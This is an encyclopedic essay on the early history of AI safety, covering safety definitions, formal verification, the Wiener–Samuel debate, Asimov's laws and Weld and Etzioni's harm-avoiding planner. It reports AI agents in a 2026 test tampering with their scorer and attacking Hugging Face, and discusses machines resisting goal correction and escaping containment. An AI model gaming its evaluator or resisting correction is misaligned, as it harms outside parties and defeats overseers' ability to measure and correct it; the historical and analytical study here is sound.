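# The early history of safe AI and whether AI systems can be shown safe in principle

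## What it means to show that an AI system is safe

Engineers call an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe when it is free of unacceptable risk of harm in the conditions in which people use it. For about as long as computers have existed, people have asked whether a machine that plans or learns can be shown to be safe. Computing pioneers, control engineers and automated-planning researchers took up the question separately from about 1950 on, and they did not all mean the same thing by "safe". Some of their apparent disagreement comes from this difference, so the term needs defining first.

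Suppose a family owns a household robot with a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, several cameras, and a neural network that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. Engineers call such a network a vision-language-action model, and they call AI that senses and acts through a machine "embodied". After dinner, someone asks the robot to clear the table. Plates, a carving knife, a lit candle and a half-full glass are on the table, and a two-year-old is holding on to its edge.

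### Harm and tolerable risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. If a robot arm holds a carving knife, the knife is a hazard. A child within reach of the arm is in a hazardous situation, a slip of the gripper would be the hazardous event, and the cut is the harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often the child stands there, how often the gripper slips, and whether anybody can still pull the child away. A designer can work on each of these separately.

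An earlier edition, ISO/IEC (1990), defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition refers instead to risk that is not tolerable, and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Neither edition requires zero risk. The 2014 edition calls it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and advises writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". A robot that handles knives will always carry some risk, and one that is never unpacked carries less risk but still some.

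ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society and taking into account cost and what is achievable. Studying the robot alone therefore can't fix the level, and the level may fall as the technology improves. In civil aviation, US guidance sets the tolerable probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely in the order of one in a billion per flight-hour. *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (Rushby, 1993), a report for American aircraft certifiers, repeats a derivation of this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight-hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are 100 possible failures. For none of them to be expected in the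 life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about 1 in 10⁹ per hour. The derivation rests on a judgement that a whole fleet should complete its service life without one such crash, and it doesn't establish how many broken wrists a family should accept from a robot.

The definition also mentions conditions of use. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and is claimed to be safe, its operating domain. A manufacturer cannot shrink this domain simply by printing "keep away from children" in the manual. ISO/IEC count reasonably foreseeable misuse along with intended use, and name children and the elderly among the users whose behaviour a designer should foresee. They also note that a home offers less control over risk than a workplace with trained staff. Among ways to reduce risk, they rank inherently safe design first (an arm too weak and soft to injure), guards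 and protective devices second (a bumper that cuts the motor on contact), and information for the user last, because guards can fail and people may not follow the manual.

### Reliable, correct and secure machines that are not safe

People often use "correct", "reliable" or "secure" to mean "safe", but a system can have each of these qualities and still be dangerous. A system is correct if it always meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. It is reliable if it very probably behaves correctly in expected use, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks.

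A household robot can be reliable, meet its specification, or be secure against attackers and still be unsafe. Suppose someone tells it to pour leftover drain cleaner into an empty lemonade bottle and put the bottle in the fridge. A reliable robot does this every time without spilling, but someone could then mistake the drain cleaner for lemonade and drink it. Or suppose its specification for clearing a table is to carry every object to the nearest free surface without dropping, tipping or breaking any. If the free surface nearest to a lit candle is a windowsill under a curtain, the robot meets its specification by putting the candle there, where it could set the curtain on fire. A robot that accepts only encrypted commands, so that strangers can't take it over, can still swing its arm into a child's head.

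A system can also be fairly safe without being correct or reliable. A robot that freezes whenever it sees a child or a blade, and leaves half the plates where they were, is neither correct nor reliable, but it may be fairly safe. Pezzè and Young (2007) use the example of traffic lights in lecture slides on software testing. Blinking lights are better than no lights, and no lights are better than green in two conflicting directions. Rushby explains that engineers define a system's failures by the service it was supposed to deliver, but define its safety by consequences outside it, which are what certifiers care about. In slides for a later panel, *Safety, Dependability, Fault Tolerance And Verification*, Rushby points out that the US aviation authority certifies planes, engines and propellers, but not software, because whole systems interact with the world and can do harm. Reliability still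 matters to safety wherever harm depends on it. For example, a gripper that slips less often lowers the risk from the knife.

### Why "correct output for every input" fails as a definition

Safety can also be defined without reference to risk, by requiring that a machine never be wrong. *Are “Safe” Computer Systems Possible?* (Summerfield, 1994), an essay in a magazine for C++ programmers, begins with this idea. Informally, it defines a safe computer system as one that produces correct output for all possible input, provided that it is not physically damaged. If the input is invalid, the correct output is a signal that it is invalid. The essay is about software in general and never mentions AI, but its argument also applies to the robot.

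A system can be shown to be correct only against a specification, and a specification can leave important cases undecided. Summerfield gives the example of a program that "will output the square root of the input". This doesn't say whether the input may be a whole number, a decimal or an algebraic expression, or what the program should do with −4 or with something that isn't a number. The instruction "Clear the table" leaves even more open, including whether a vase should stay, whether a person with a half-full glass has finished, and what to do if a child is present.

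Suppose somebody writes a specification with no gaps, in an unambiguous mathematical language as Summerfield recommends, and then proves that the program conforms to it. The system is now correct, but its specification may still demand something harmful, and with certain inputs the system will then behave in what Summerfield calls "a dangerous (but correct) way". The proof cannot reveal this kind of mistake, of which the candle on the windowsill is an example, because it only checks the program against the specification. The definition therefore counts some dangerous systems as safe and some harmless ones as unsafe. A robot that stacks the plates in the wrong order, for example, has produced wrong output but hurt nobody. Robertson makes this second point in *Guest Editorial*, an introduction to papers on AI programs that reason from stored expert knowledge, noting that an imprecise answer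 may be good enough for the decision at hand and that whether it endangers anyone depends on where people use the program.

### Checking the machine and checking the demand

Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system capture what people need. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) adds that verification compares two descriptions with each other, so a computer can do much of it, while validation compares a description with actual needs, so it involves human judgement and room for dispute. In the example of the candle, verification succeeds and validation should have caught the fault. The distinction is less clear in daily work. According to *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a US committee's report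 on the Space Shuttle's software, practitioners ran the two as one effort. The distinction is still essential to the question of what anyone can prove, because a proof is part of verification, and nobody can prove that a specification contains everything a family cares about.

The demands fall into two classes, which need different kinds of proof. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the gripper never touches a person while it holds a blade. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the table is eventually clear. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a property as the set of runs it allows.

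- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could bring it back into P. The bad thing has happened at an identifiable moment and nothing can undo it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch, whatever has happened in it, has at least one continuation that lies in P. It is never too late for the good thing.

A recording of one evening can therefore show that the robot has broken a safety property, but no finite recording can show that it has broken a liveness property, because the robot might still clear the table tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns this liveness property into a safety property. If the table must be clear within ten minutes, a ten-minute recording is enough to show that the robot has failed. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness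 property, so any requirement that fits their model can be split into something to avoid and something to achieve.

The technical term "safety" has less to do with harm than it suggests. Serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property, but violating it may injure no one. Preventing harm can also require liveness, since a gripper that has closed on a child's hand must let go. A robot that never moves would satisfy the rule about blades but fail to release the hand.

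### Three questions that people run together

Three questions about safety can have different answers: whether a particular robot is safe, whether anybody can show that it is safe, and whether a single procedure can determine, correctly and in finite time, whether any given AI system is safe. For example, the robot may pose as little risk as one could wish and never hurt anyone in its working life, but have a neural network so large that nobody ever finds a convincing argument that the robot is safe.

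Near the end of the essay, Summerfield moves from what people can guarantee about an AI system to whether the system is safe. Summerfield predicts that provably correct systems may arrive but will not be safe "except by remotest chance", because nobody can guarantee that a specification never demands dangerous behaviour. This conclusion follows only if "safe" means that harm is impossible. Under the standards bodies' definition, a system with an imperfect specification is safe as long as the remaining risk is tolerable. The lack of a guarantee only reduces people's confidence that the risk is tolerable.

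A result of Alan Turing's bears on the third question. He proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually halts. Such a question, which no single procedure can answer correctly in finite time for every case, is called undecidable. Pezzè and Young explain that almost every interesting property of what programs do is also undecidable, because an infallible checker for the property could be used to build a checker for halting, which Turing proved impossible. They conclude only that each checking technique fails to give a correct answer in finite time for at least one program. It does not follow that the technique fails on most programs, or on the particular program someone wants to check.

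Some programs can be proved to follow a rule, even though Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. Suppose the robot's arm has a speed governor, a short program that sets the speed to stop, slow or fast. It takes three inputs: the distance to the nearest person, in ten bands; the kind of object in the gripper, in four classes; and whether the contact bumper is pressed. The governor must never pick "fast" when a person is within a metre, and must always pick "stop" when the bumper is pressed. There are 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 possible combinations of inputs, so a person can check them all by hand and settle whether the governor follows the rule. Model checking, a standard method of verification, does the same for systems that change over time, by searching every reachable state of a finite model.

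Checking every case quickly becomes impractical as programs grow. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. Pezzè and Young estimate that trying them all, at a billionth of a second each, would take about 30,000 years. Since 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, the correct figure is nearer 600 years, which is still too long. A general proof avoids this problem because a single argument about how digits carry covers every pair. Pezzè and Young concede that verifying larger programs can fail in theory and often does in practice.

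Engineers can get around this by choosing what they build and what they check. If they cannot verify that the arm never bruises anyone, they may still be able to verify that it never moves fast enough to bruise. The second property guarantees the first, but requiring it rules out some faster arms that would have done no harm. Summerfield similarly proposes writing whole programs in a restricted language in which every loop has a fixed upper limit, so that every program is certain to finish. This settles whether the programs halt, but some questions about their outputs over all inputs remain undecidable. Even so, a program written to be checked can be verified, even if an arbitrary program may not be.

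Formal proof is only one way to show that an AI system is safe. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) calls more broadly for developers to produce direct evidence that their software is dependable. Such evidence comes in three kinds. A proof derives a property from a mathematical description of the system. Testing means running the system in a sample of situations and inferring from the results how it will behave in the rest. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) gives the example of a village that wants a football pitch beside a cliff. The village must consider both whether a fence would deal with the danger and whether the fence would hold when players run into it.

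### A short chronology

Turing published his proof about halting in 1936, and in 1950 asked whether machines can think. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that machines might pursue ends their makers did not intend, and Arthur Samuel, whose program had learned to play draughts, denied it. Leslie Lamport described safety and liveness properties in 1977. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) reported growing concern about programs that advise on decisions in medicine and industrial process control. In 1994, the year of Summerfield's essay, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to write a ban on harm into planning software, and in 1995 the control engineer M. G. Rodd asked whether AI could be trusted with hazardous equipment. Much of the AI of those years followed rules that people had written and could read. In the 2020s developers began to control robots with vision-language-action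 models, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

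## Whether a machine can pursue ends its makers did not intend

If a robot sets a candle down under a curtain because its specification demands it, the fault lies with whoever wrote the specification. In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about how dangerous such faults could become once machines learn. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Samuel was an engineer at IBM whose program had learned to play draughts (checkers in the United States). Wiener's article appeared on 6 May, and Samuel's reply, subtitled "A Refutation", on 16 September.

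The number of general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing rose from seven in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004).

### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues against the belief, which he attributes to "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, and that people can therefore always correct the machine.

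1. Learning machines can go beyond the limits of their designers. Wiener reports that a draughts program can beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and practice, with tactics that nobody foresaw.
2. Machines act faster than people can understand and correct them. Wiener grants that people may be able to comprehend any machine sooner or later, but by then the machine may long since have finished.
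3. A machine pursues the purpose that people state, which may differ from the one they have in mind.

Norbert Wiener concludes that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interrupt must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The second premise concerns information as much as speed. Wiener compares the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because he no longer senses where his limbs are. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help an operator who can't tell in time that something is going wrong.

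Wiener draws on stories about magic that grants wishes literally to support the third premise. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's most serious practical case is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its makers could not train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably kill everyone. They would have to train it on a war game, using the rules for winning as a substitute for what the country wants. If those rules left something out, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points.

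Another of his examples is weaker. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This illustrates the third premise well enough but hardly the second, because the owner had six months to check the warehouse, so the machinery was not too fast for him.

The premises also depend on one another, because a misstated purpose does little damage if somebody can stop the machine in time, and a fast machine with the right purpose doesn't need stopping. Wiener argues that a misstated purpose is dangerous in a machine too fast to stop, but he does not estimate how often the two will occur together.

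Elsewhere in the article, Wiener also argues from an analogy with slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he writes, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. He adds that as machines improve, the rule of machines foretold by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler comes nearer. Hong reads him as saying that it had already arrived, but Wiener does not go that far. Unlike the monkey's paw, a slave has wishes of his own, and this difference matters for Arthur Samuel's reply.

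### How the draughts program learned

Both men argued from Samuel's program. It looked several moves ahead and scored each position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the only features are the program's lead in pieces, with a weight of 4, and its lead in available moves, with a weight of 1. One line of play leaves the program one piece ahead but with two fewer moves than its opponent, for a score of 4 − 2 = 2. Another leaves the pieces level but gives the program three more moves, for a score of 3, so the program chooses the second. If the weight on pieces rises to 6, the scores become 4 and 3, and the program chooses the first.

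Samuel tried two ways of learning. In one, the program stored positions with their scores and reused them. In the other, it scored a position directly, scored it again by looking ahead, and adjusted its own weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score. Samuel reported in 1959 that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine play to beat its programmer, a little faster than Wiener's figure. The program started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that people thought relevant. Samuel didn't know the correct weights, or even whether a given feature was good or bad, so he specified neither.

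Wiener's first premise was therefore true of at least one machine, though beating its programmer did not make the program a master player. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program's success gave the false impression that draughts was solved, and researchers largely neglected the game for more than 25 years.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel drew the opposite conclusion from the same program. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply, which also has three premises.

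1. A machine is not a genie. It works without magic and has no will.
2. The intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that it derives from these by the programmer's rules.
3. Malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.

Samuel concluded that a machine cannot develop ends of its own. He allowed that a program might change the rules by which it forms subsidiary intentions, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after somebody had instructed it how to proceed. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

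The press took this as reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts say electronic brains are no threat to man's world. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

### Whether the reply answers the warning

The claim that everything a machine does was "put in" can mean that it all follows from the machine's program and data, or that somebody foresaw and wanted it all. Samuel is right in the first sense. The draughts program's weights followed from its rules and the games it played, and the glut of bottles followed from the instruction to maximise output. But he needs the second sense to refute Wiener, and his own program is a counterexample, since he did not know what weights it would find.

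In 1950, Alan Turing answered an objection from Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out what to expect of them. He thought it a fallacy to suppose that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

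Samuel's second premise is close to Wiener's third. If a machine acts on the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", it acts on the specification, including any mistakes in it. Subsidiary intentions add to the problem, because the steps a machine derives from a stated goal may include some its makers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. A machine needs no will of its own for any of this to happen. The monkey's paw in Wiener's article is dangerous because it grants exactly what someone has wished for, and a machine that follows its specification exactly can be dangerous in the same way, even though, as Samuel wrote, it is not a genie and does not work by magic.

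Samuel's own draughts program may have shown the fault on a small scale. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the program's learning rule rewarded agreement between its quick score for a position and the score it reached by looking ahead, and did not directly reward winning. A set of weights could therefore give perfectly consistent scores and be useless for draughts. Samuel saw the program get worse during long sessions of play against itself, and had to reset its largest weight to zero. He thought it had got stuck with poor weights that small changes could not improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead have drifted towards consistent scores that had little to do with winning. Either way, the harm was a few lost games, and Samuel had plenty of time to correct it.

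The reply is stronger against the argument from slavery. A slave dominates his master because he wants things for himself, and Wiener gives no reason to think that a draughts program wants anything. Samuel's closing dilemma is less persuasive. Samuel assumes that nothing mechanical could have a will, but philosophers since Hobbes and Hume have argued that people can act from a will of their own even if physical causes determine everything they do.

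Samuel's and Wiener's accounts of the danger were closer than their tone suggests. In a paper from the early 1950s, before his warnings, Wiener said that machines threaten people only as a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) judged this still valid, but called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. Yet in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview from those later years, Wiener described the danger of machines getting the upper hand as "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men blamed people, but they differed over whether people would notice their mistakes in time to correct them, and the claim that a machine has no will cannot settle that disagreement.

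### Turing, Good and machines that build better machines

Wiener thought that the brain would long remain superior to the machine at some level. Turing had been less confident. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he didn't say what ends the machines would pursue. His conclusion assumes that greater intelligence brings control, and he offered little support for this beyond a reference to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

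I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a more explicit argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first step follows from the definition, but the explosion does not, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good simply asserted that it would "unquestionably" happen.

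Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people could rely on the machine's advice about controlling it only if it were already docile, and Good did not explain how to make it so. If he was right about the explosion, his argument also strengthens Wiener's second premise, because people would have less and less time to find a mistake in the machine's purpose and be less and less able to understand what it was doing.

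### From a warning to an engineering problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, took up the missing explanation in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He rejected the picture of the machine as a resentful slave, since a designed mind need not have the drives that evolution gave people. He also rejected the plan of building a mind with arbitrary goals and then restraining it. He proposed that the machine should treat its programmers' statements about its goals as fallible evidence of what they meant, not as the final definition of those goals. The proposal addresses Wiener's third premise, but somebody still has to specify how the machine should infer what people mean from what they say, and that specification can be wrong too.

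In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI at the initiative of its president, Eric Horvitz. The panel's members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. A person can therefore doubt Good's argument and still regard Wiener's third premise as a practical problem.

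Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, sided with Good and tried to make the worry a branch of engineering. By artificial general intelligence they mean AI of roughly human ability or above. They think constraints on such a system's behaviour would fail, because a machine more intelligent than its makers could find ways around them. They regard locking it in sealed hardware and allowing it only to answer questions as a stopgap. As an example of a safe question, they imagine a scientist who has two candidate cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, and asks the machine which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years, but the machine designed neither cure, so it cannot have hidden a trick in either.

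In their view, the machine needs the right goals from the start and must keep them while it redesigns itself. They set as a grand challenge a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it and its next upgrade are safe. They acknowledge that others, including the AI researcher Shane Legg, doubt that anyone could prove this.

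Yampolskiy and Fox also argue that a machine need not rebel to be dangerous. They expect one with the wrong goals to destroy people as a side effect, by using up resources that people need to live. They expect it to keep those goals because changing them would make the present ones less likely to be achieved. They borrow an example from Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. If this is right, a mistake in the stated purpose becomes much harder to correct, since the machine has a reason to resist the correction. The argument applies to a system that plans around its own future and can foresee a change to its goals. Samuel's program did neither, and he could reset its weights without resistance.

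Yampolskiy and Fox ask for a proof that a machine will retain its goals, and for a goal system that covers the whole range of human values at once. Such a proof would hold just as well for bad goals as for good ones, so it would verify that the machine keeps its goals without validating the goals themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox know that the goals are hard to get right, and warn that a machine built to maximise happiness might leave people passively receiving current to the brain's pleasure centres. But they don't say how anyone would check that the goal system had left no human value out.

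### The agents and the scorer

For decades, both sides of this dispute had to rely on examples from draughts and on thought experiments. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured the agents' skill at breaking into software, and an automated scorer was to decide whether each agent had passed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to fool or tamper with the scorer. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

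OpenAI wanted to measure a skill and used the score as a proxy for it, much as a war game uses points as a proxy for the national interest. According to METR, the agents pursued the score, as Wiener's third premise would suggest. Samuel could have called finding out about the scorer a subsidiary intention, which the agents derived from a goal that people had given them. That description fits the case, but it would not have reassured the people at Hugging Face. METR's finding that the agents pursued the score is an interpretation of what they wrote and did, and METR cautions that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The finding also does not address whether the agents had a will of their own, and the attack can be explained without one.

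## Writing the ban on harm as a rule a robot can follow

People who can't say in full what a machine should achieve may still be able to say what it must never do, and to rank that ban above any order. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the best-known example. He had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, and in 1940 he and the editor John W. Campbell drew up three laws for robots, which first appeared in the story "Runaround" in 1942. In substance they are:

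1. A robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In the stories, engineers build the laws into every robot's brain, so that a robot cannot choose to break them.

### Why Asimov's laws fail as a design

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, read Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment about a way of controlling machines. He sorted the failures Asimov imagined by their causes.

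Many of the problems in Asimov's robot stories come from ambiguous words. In one story, somebody orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, being far stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins a control mechanism. "Harm" is harder to interpret than "firmly". In another story, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. The First Law also protects only those whom the robot classes as human, so whoever defines "human" decides whom the robot may injure.

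Other failures arise because a robot must predict consequences and weigh them. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl as he snatches her from the path of a tractor. Read strictly, the ban on injury forbids this, but the clause about inaction requires it. A robot may also not know that its action will contribute to harm. In another plot, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, a second robot serves the milk, and the person who drinks it dies of poisoning. A character complains that the First Law covers only harm the robot knows about.

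In "Runaround", two of the laws conflict. A robot called Speedy has a weak order to fetch selenium from a dangerous place and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. The two balance at a certain distance from the danger, so Speedy circles it. The robotics website Robohub recounts that the people in charge free the robot by putting their own lives at risk, because the First Law outweighs the other two. If the Second Law had always outranked the Third, Speedy would have obeyed the order and never circled. But ranking the laws doesn't help when the conflict lies within one of them, as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one.

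Clarke also asked how anyone would check that a robot has the laws and obeys them. In one story, officials obtain robots without the clause about inaction, because ordinary robots keep rescuing staff from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. The remaining half of the law protects people much less than its wording suggests, because a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and would then be free not to catch it.

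In 1985 Asimov added a "zeroth" law, ranked above the other three, that forbids robots to harm humanity as a whole. To follow it, a robot must estimate how its actions will affect everyone, and in the novels the robots come to manipulate people for their own good. The stories also depend on laws Asimov never stated, such as one that forbids robots to help build a robot exempt from the laws. Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain what robots do.

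That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Asimov needed plots, and he said the laws were just ambiguous enough to supply them. His stories are good evidence that three short sentences of English leave dangerous cases open, but little evidence about whether a rule with a narrower subject and an exact meaning would do the same. Clarke thought that usable laws would need a "much more formal approach", though he feared that the politics of agreeing on them would produce only "fuzzy generalities".

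### Four questions about harm

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried the formal approach. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. They imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also imagined a software agent that receives an order to bring a disk below 90% full and deletes somebody's irreplaceable documents. Both agents achieve exactly the goal they were given, which is the fault that Wiener had warned of. The two researchers asked four questions:

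1. How can anyone define "harm" exactly?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an unworkable amount of computation?
3. What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should it stop a person from harming herself?

To answer the first two questions, Weld and Etzioni chose a limited language for rules. It can express less than a system that scores every state of the world by how good or bad it is, but a program can check its rules quickly. They decided against scoring because, at worst, the agent would have to examine every plan to find the best one. Having the agent prove in a general logic of time, before each action, that the action is harmless also takes too much computation. Engineers could instead design an agent's reactions by hand, but they would have to start again for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

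### A rule against disturbing things

Their agent relies on a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to a goal. The planner takes a description of the initial state and a list of each action's required conditions and effects. For example, moving a cup from the table to the shelf requires the cup to be on the table, and the effects are that the cup is on the shelf and no longer on the table.

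Weld and Etzioni add constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in the initial state is also true after each action in the plan. They call an agent "safe" if it guarantees that it will obey all its dont-disturb constraints. This definition is stricter than freedom from unacceptable risk because it allows no exceptions, but it is narrower because it covers only what somebody has written down.

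Their main example protects documents that have no backup. In words, it reads:

dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f still exists)

The letter f stands for any file, so the constraint has one instance per file. For paper.tex, the instance is "paper.tex is on tape, or paper.tex still exists". If paper.tex exists at the start, the agent can make this false only by deleting the file when there is no copy on tape.

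The definition forbids certain changes but does not require any condition to hold. Suppose C is the condition that other users cannot read any of a politician's files. If they can already read one of the files when the agent starts, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any of the others readable.

### Four ways to deal with a threat

Each time the planner considers adding an action, it compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Suppose the agent has to free disk space and considers deleting paper.tex. After the deletion, the protected statement can be true only if the document is on tape, so the deletion breaks the constraint if it is not. The planner can respond in four ways.

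1. It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start. That fails here, because paper.tex exists at the start. It would work for a scratch file that the agent had made earlier in the same plan, because no such file existed at the start and the constraint never covered it.
2. It can confront the threat if the effect happens only under some condition, by preventing the condition. That fails too, because the command deletes paper.tex unconditionally. If the command instead emptied a temporary folder, it would delete paper.tex only if the document was in that folder, and the agent could move it out first.
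3. It can evade the threat by making sure that the protected statement stays true in another way. Here the planner adds a step that copies paper.tex to tape before the deletion.
4. It can refuse to add the action and look for another way to free space. If there is none, the agent turns down the order.

In this example the agent can only evade or refuse. The user keeps the document either way, and also gets the disk space if the agent can copy the document to tape.

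Comparing an action's effects with the constraint takes little computation. Once somebody has put the constraint into a standard form, the time grows in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of simple statements in the effects and c is the number in the constraint. Deleting paper.tex has one relevant effect and the constraint has two parts, so the check takes two comparisons. An action with 10 effects and a constraint with 50 parts would need 500. Refusing takes a fixed time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state.

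Weld and Etzioni could not put a similar limit on the number of plans the planner has to examine. Refusing some actions leaves fewer plans to try, which may speed up the search, but it may also force the planner to search much deeper, or forever. An agent stuck in such a search does no damage, but it also fails to free any disk space.

### Why these constraints never contradict one another

Ordinary rules about what must be true can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, one person might require that a kitchen door always be open for ventilation, and another that it always be shut to keep smoke in. Whether a given set of such rules is consistent is undecidable.

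Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints can always be obeyed together, because an agent that does nothing keeps true whatever was true at the start. For example, if a door is open at the start, the constraint to keep it open forbids the agent to shut it, and the constraint to keep it shut has no effect.

They claim that even dont-disturb(P and not P) makes sense as a ban on changing whether P is true. Their definition doesn't support this, because "P and not P" is never true at the start, so the constraint protects nothing. Two separate constraints, one for P and one for not-P, would have the effect they describe.

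The constraints are consistent, but they protect only conditions that hold at the start. Suppose a family's robot has the constraint that no person is injured, and the grandmother already has a broken wrist. The statement "she is not injured" is false at the start, so the robot could break her other wrist without violating the constraint. To protect her, somebody would have to write a separate constraint for each kind of injury. Consistency also does not guarantee that the agent can do anything useful, since enough constraints will rule out every plan except doing nothing.

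### Clearing up, and the order of priority

Some changes are acceptable if the agent reverses them before it finishes. Weld and Etzioni write this rule as restore(C). Every instance of C that is true in W₀ must be true again in Wₙ, after the last action, unless the goal itself requires it to be false. With the constraint restore(f is compressed), an agent that uncompresses old mail to search for a message has to compress it again.

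They answer their third question with a strict ranking, in which dont-disturb overrides orders and orders override restore. If an agent can free disk space only by deleting documents that have no backup, it refuses. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it still carries out the order. The ranking uses no weights, so the agent cannot get stuck at a balance point as Speedy did.

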